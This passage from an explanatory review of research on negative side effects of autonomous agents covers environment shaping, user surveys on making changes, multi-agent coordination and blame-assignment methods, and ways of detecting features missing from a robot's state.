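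They tested this version with 10 to 300 cars, each with a slack of 25%. Shaping substantially reduced the total harm as the number of cars grew. Feedback sometimes did about as well with fewer cars, but someone had to supervise each car separately. For 300 cars, limiting the number of changes reduced the average computing time from 752 to 491 seconds.

### Would people make the changes?

Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein on users' attitudes to side effects as evidence that people are generally willing to make minor changes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report figures from two surveys, one about a household robot and one about a self-driving car. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed 180 valid responses to each survey.

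| Question | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | A protective sheet on the surface | A sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed |
| Willing to make the change | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Willing to pay, among those willing to make it | 64.39% at $10 | 62.04% at $50 |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that about 48% of all respondents would buy the sheet and 57% would buy the sensor. The questions were hypothetical and were about changes somebody else had already chosen, so the surveys don't show whether owners would notice the harm, think of a suitable remedy or keep applying it.

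The sensor is also weak evidence for environment shaping, because it gives the car the missing feature and leaves the road unchanged. The high figure may mean that people would rather buy a better car than alter its surroundings, but the survey didn't ask them to choose.

Most respondents were willing to tolerate the side effects at first. In the household survey, 77% would tolerate a robot that sprayed water on the wall. In the driving survey, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes and 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. About a third of respondents in the household survey and 43% in the driving survey said their trust might suffer if the side effects continued. This suggests many people would accept an imperfect robot at first but would expect someone to fix it.

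### When shaping is a poor remedy

A homeowner can move a rug, but some changes require skills or authority that the owner doesn't have. A driver, for example, can't repair the road. The algorithm doesn't represent this difference and assumes that the owner can make every change on the list.

A permanent change can also interfere with other tasks. A barrier that keeps the box-pushing robot off the rug might block a cleaning robot that needs to vacuum it, or create a new hazard for the owner. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to an agent that repeats the same task and leave interference with other agents to future work. In their overview, they add that shaping doesn't suit an agent whose model and policy change often. For example, a software update could send the robot across the rug's new position.

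The person also has to predict the robot's behaviour from a sample of its trips, and may have to test many changes when the list is long. The robot has to plan again for each test, which can take a lot of computation with a large model. Policy-preserving changes avoid this replanning, but the person can't always identify them in advance without knowing what is in the robot's model.

### Harm that belongs to a whole trajectory

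Some harm can't be attributed to a single action, even when the agent's sensors cover everything relevant. Suppose the penalty for the carpet that wears through on its fiftieth crossing is 20. If the robot spreads this penalty evenly over the crossings, each one gets a penalty of 0.4. The robot then expects 25 crossings to do 10 units of harm, when they actually do none, and may waste time on unnecessary detours.

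Adding a count of rug crossings to the state would multiply the number of states by about fifty, and someone would first have to work out that crossings matter. Low and colleagues' learned trip summaries remove the need to work this out, but a robot that can't distinguish rug from bare floor can't count its crossings directly.

Environment shaping can address this kind of harm because the person judges the robot's policy as a whole. An owner who sees that the robot will use the same strip of carpet every day can put a mat there before the carpet wears out, without estimating the harm of any one crossing.

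### Harm that only a group can cause

In a team of robots, the missing feature may be what the other robots are doing. One robot carrying a large shelf through a corridor leaves enough space for people, but two such robots block it. If each robot's state contains only its own position and load, the same action in the same state is only sometimes harmful, so feedback becomes contradictory, as it does with the rug.

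*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that cause harm only when they act together. In its main example, robots push boxes in neighbouring rooms. Pushing a box over certain parts of the floor makes noise, which becomes a problem when two neighbours do it at the same time. Each robot can make progress on its own task independently, so the robots need to coordinate only to limit the side effect.

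They assume that only small groups interact and that the robots already have a graph showing which ones do. The joint penalty is then a sum over groups:

$$R_N(s,a)=\sum_l R_l(s_l,a_l)$$

where $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of the robots in group $l$. The robots learn to avoid the harm in four steps:

1. A simulator asks a person to approve or reject combinations of states and actions, and trains a random forest to predict the penalty for other combinations.
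2. Each robot learns the values of actions for its own task and keeps only those within its slack.
3. One robot in each group keeps a table of values $Q_l$ for the group's side effects.
4. The robots exchange messages with their neighbours to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest total harm.

After each step, the group updates its table with the penalty $r_l$ it received:

$$Q_l(s_l,a_l)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_l(s_l,a_l)+\alpha\big[r_l+\gamma\,Q_l(s_l',a_l^{*})\big]$$

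Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s_l'$ is the group's next state and $a_l^{*}$ is its part of the best combination of actions. This is lexicographic Q-learning with the task first, except that the robots choose jointly when they reach the second objective.

Choudhury and colleagues compared the method with two others in which the robots don't coordinate. One split each joint penalty equally among the robots. The other gave each robot its own penalty function, which would be hard to obtain in practice. The coordinated robots did the least harm in every box-pushing problem. With six robots, they eliminated about 60% of the harm, compared with about 50% for the robots that split the penalty. With seven robots on larger floors, they eliminated 90%.

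The table shows the average percentage of the allowed slack that the robots used in these problems.

| Robots | Coordinated | Equal split | Individual penalties supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.06 | 6.63 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 7.45 | 5.23 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 9.47 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 35.91 | 45.65 | 26.36 |

Coordination used less slack than an equal split in every case, though the difference was small with five robots. The largest reduction in harm came with seven robots, but that case also used far more slack than the others.

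In a second domain, robots painted walls and caused congestion when more than one entered a narrow corridor. Penalties learned from simulated feedback eliminated about half of the side effects. Choudhury and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no mistakes and that the forest captures it correctly.

The box-pushing robots had no feature for noisy areas of the floor either. Their states contained coordinates, so they could learn which places they should avoid using at the same time. They would have to learn this again in another building.

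### Dividing the blame

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) object that the message-passing problem is intractable for large teams. They divide the joint penalty among the robots so that each can plan alone.

It isn't obvious how to divide blame fairly among agents. If two robots block a corridor and either could clear it by leaving, blaming each for all the harm it could have prevented would count the harm twice. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines an agent's marginal inefficiency as the gain to the team if that agent alone switched to its best policy. A blame attribution method then has to turn such quantities into a score for each agent.

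Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a central monitor to divide the blame for side effects among the robots. Each robot first plans for its own task. The monitor then calculates the penalty for the harm that the combined policies would cause, and sets each robot's share based on how the penalty would change if that robot's contribution were different. It varies only the features that cause the harm and that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf, because changing the robot's position as well could assign blame for something irrelevant.

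Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$, as a positive number, $R_N^{*}$ the largest possible penalty, and $m_i(s)$ the lowest penalty that robot $i$ could produce by changing its own contribution. The blame for robot $i$ is

$$b_i(s)=\tfrac12\big(R_N^{*}+\epsilon+R_N(s)-m_i(s)\big),\qquad B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second formula makes the shares add up to the joint penalty.

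Suppose the largest possible penalty is 10 and two robots in a corridor have a joint penalty of 6. The first has a large shelf, and swapping it for a small one would reduce the joint penalty to 2. The second already has a small shelf, and its only alternative would raise the joint penalty to 9. Ignoring $\epsilon$, their values of $b_i$ are 7 and 3.5, so the first robot gets a penalty of 4 and the second a penalty of 2. The second robot therefore gets a third of the total even though changing its shelf would increase the joint penalty.

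Each robot adds its share of the penalty to its model as a second reward function and plans again, with its task ranked first. These shares cover only the original policies, and new policies may cause harm in other states. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict each robot's penalty in those states, which avoids repeating the process after every change.

The experiments covered underwater robots near coral, kitchen robots near rubbish bins and warehouse robots in corridors. The method consistently reduced harm more than the alternatives, with only half of the robots changing their policies. The version with the most training data took 5.7 minutes for 100 underwater robots and 19 minutes for 100 warehouse robots, but 288 minutes for 100 kitchen robots.

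Another test used two TurtleBots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. When the robots ignored side effects, they were in harmful states 40.33% of the time, compared with 10.33% under the new method. An established method of assigning blame, adapted to the same task, gave 38.86%. A method that added concern for others to each robot's reward gave 46.83%, which was worse than ignoring side effects.

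Dividing the penalty makes planning easier but doesn't give the robots the missing information. In the warehouse, a robot's state records its own shelf and whether it is in a corridor, but not where the other robots are. The robot may therefore take a longer route with a large shelf even when the corridor is empty. Choudhury and colleagues avoid this by letting neighbouring robots observe one another, which requires more communication.

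### Finding out that a feature is missing

Different answers to what looks like the same question can also show that the robot's description is incomplete. They prove it if the harm always follows from the same action in the same conditions and people never make mistakes. Real answers contain mistakes, so the robot would need to check whether the disagreement has a pattern.

The robot could ask again about the same squares. If people consistently object on one square and never on another, something about the squares probably differs. If the answers on a single square keep changing, the person may be making mistakes, or the cause may be something that moves, such as a pedestrian. The robot could then compare when people objected.

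The robot would learn from this that a feature is missing, but not which one. If its camera already distinguishes rug from bare floor, a designer could add the surface type to the state and reuse the old answers. If none of its sensors can tell them apart, the robot needs new hardware or help from the owner. Merker and colleagues' targeted questions help only once the robot has the feature.

A robot may also detect something unfamiliar before anyone objects, as the robot using inverse reward design did in Lavaland. A robot couldn't detect a rug this way if the rug produced the same sensor readings as bare floor.

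### Who has to notice the harm

With environment shaping, the robot's model doesn't need a feature for the side effect, but the person must recognise the harm in the sample trips. The two methods for teams also depend on someone recognising the harm. The simulator of Choudhury and colleagues learns from a person's approval, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume the monitor already has a model of the harm, either from its designers or from human feedback. Impact measures can work without anyone identifying the harm, but only if the state records the change.

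People often can't recognise a side effect until it has happened. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and spread them around a house while it continued cleaning. An owner who has heard of this can keep pets out of the room, even if the robot can't detect the mess. Saisubramanian and colleagues created a public repository of side effects from news articles and scientific reports, and invited users to submit their own, so that others could prevent the same harm.
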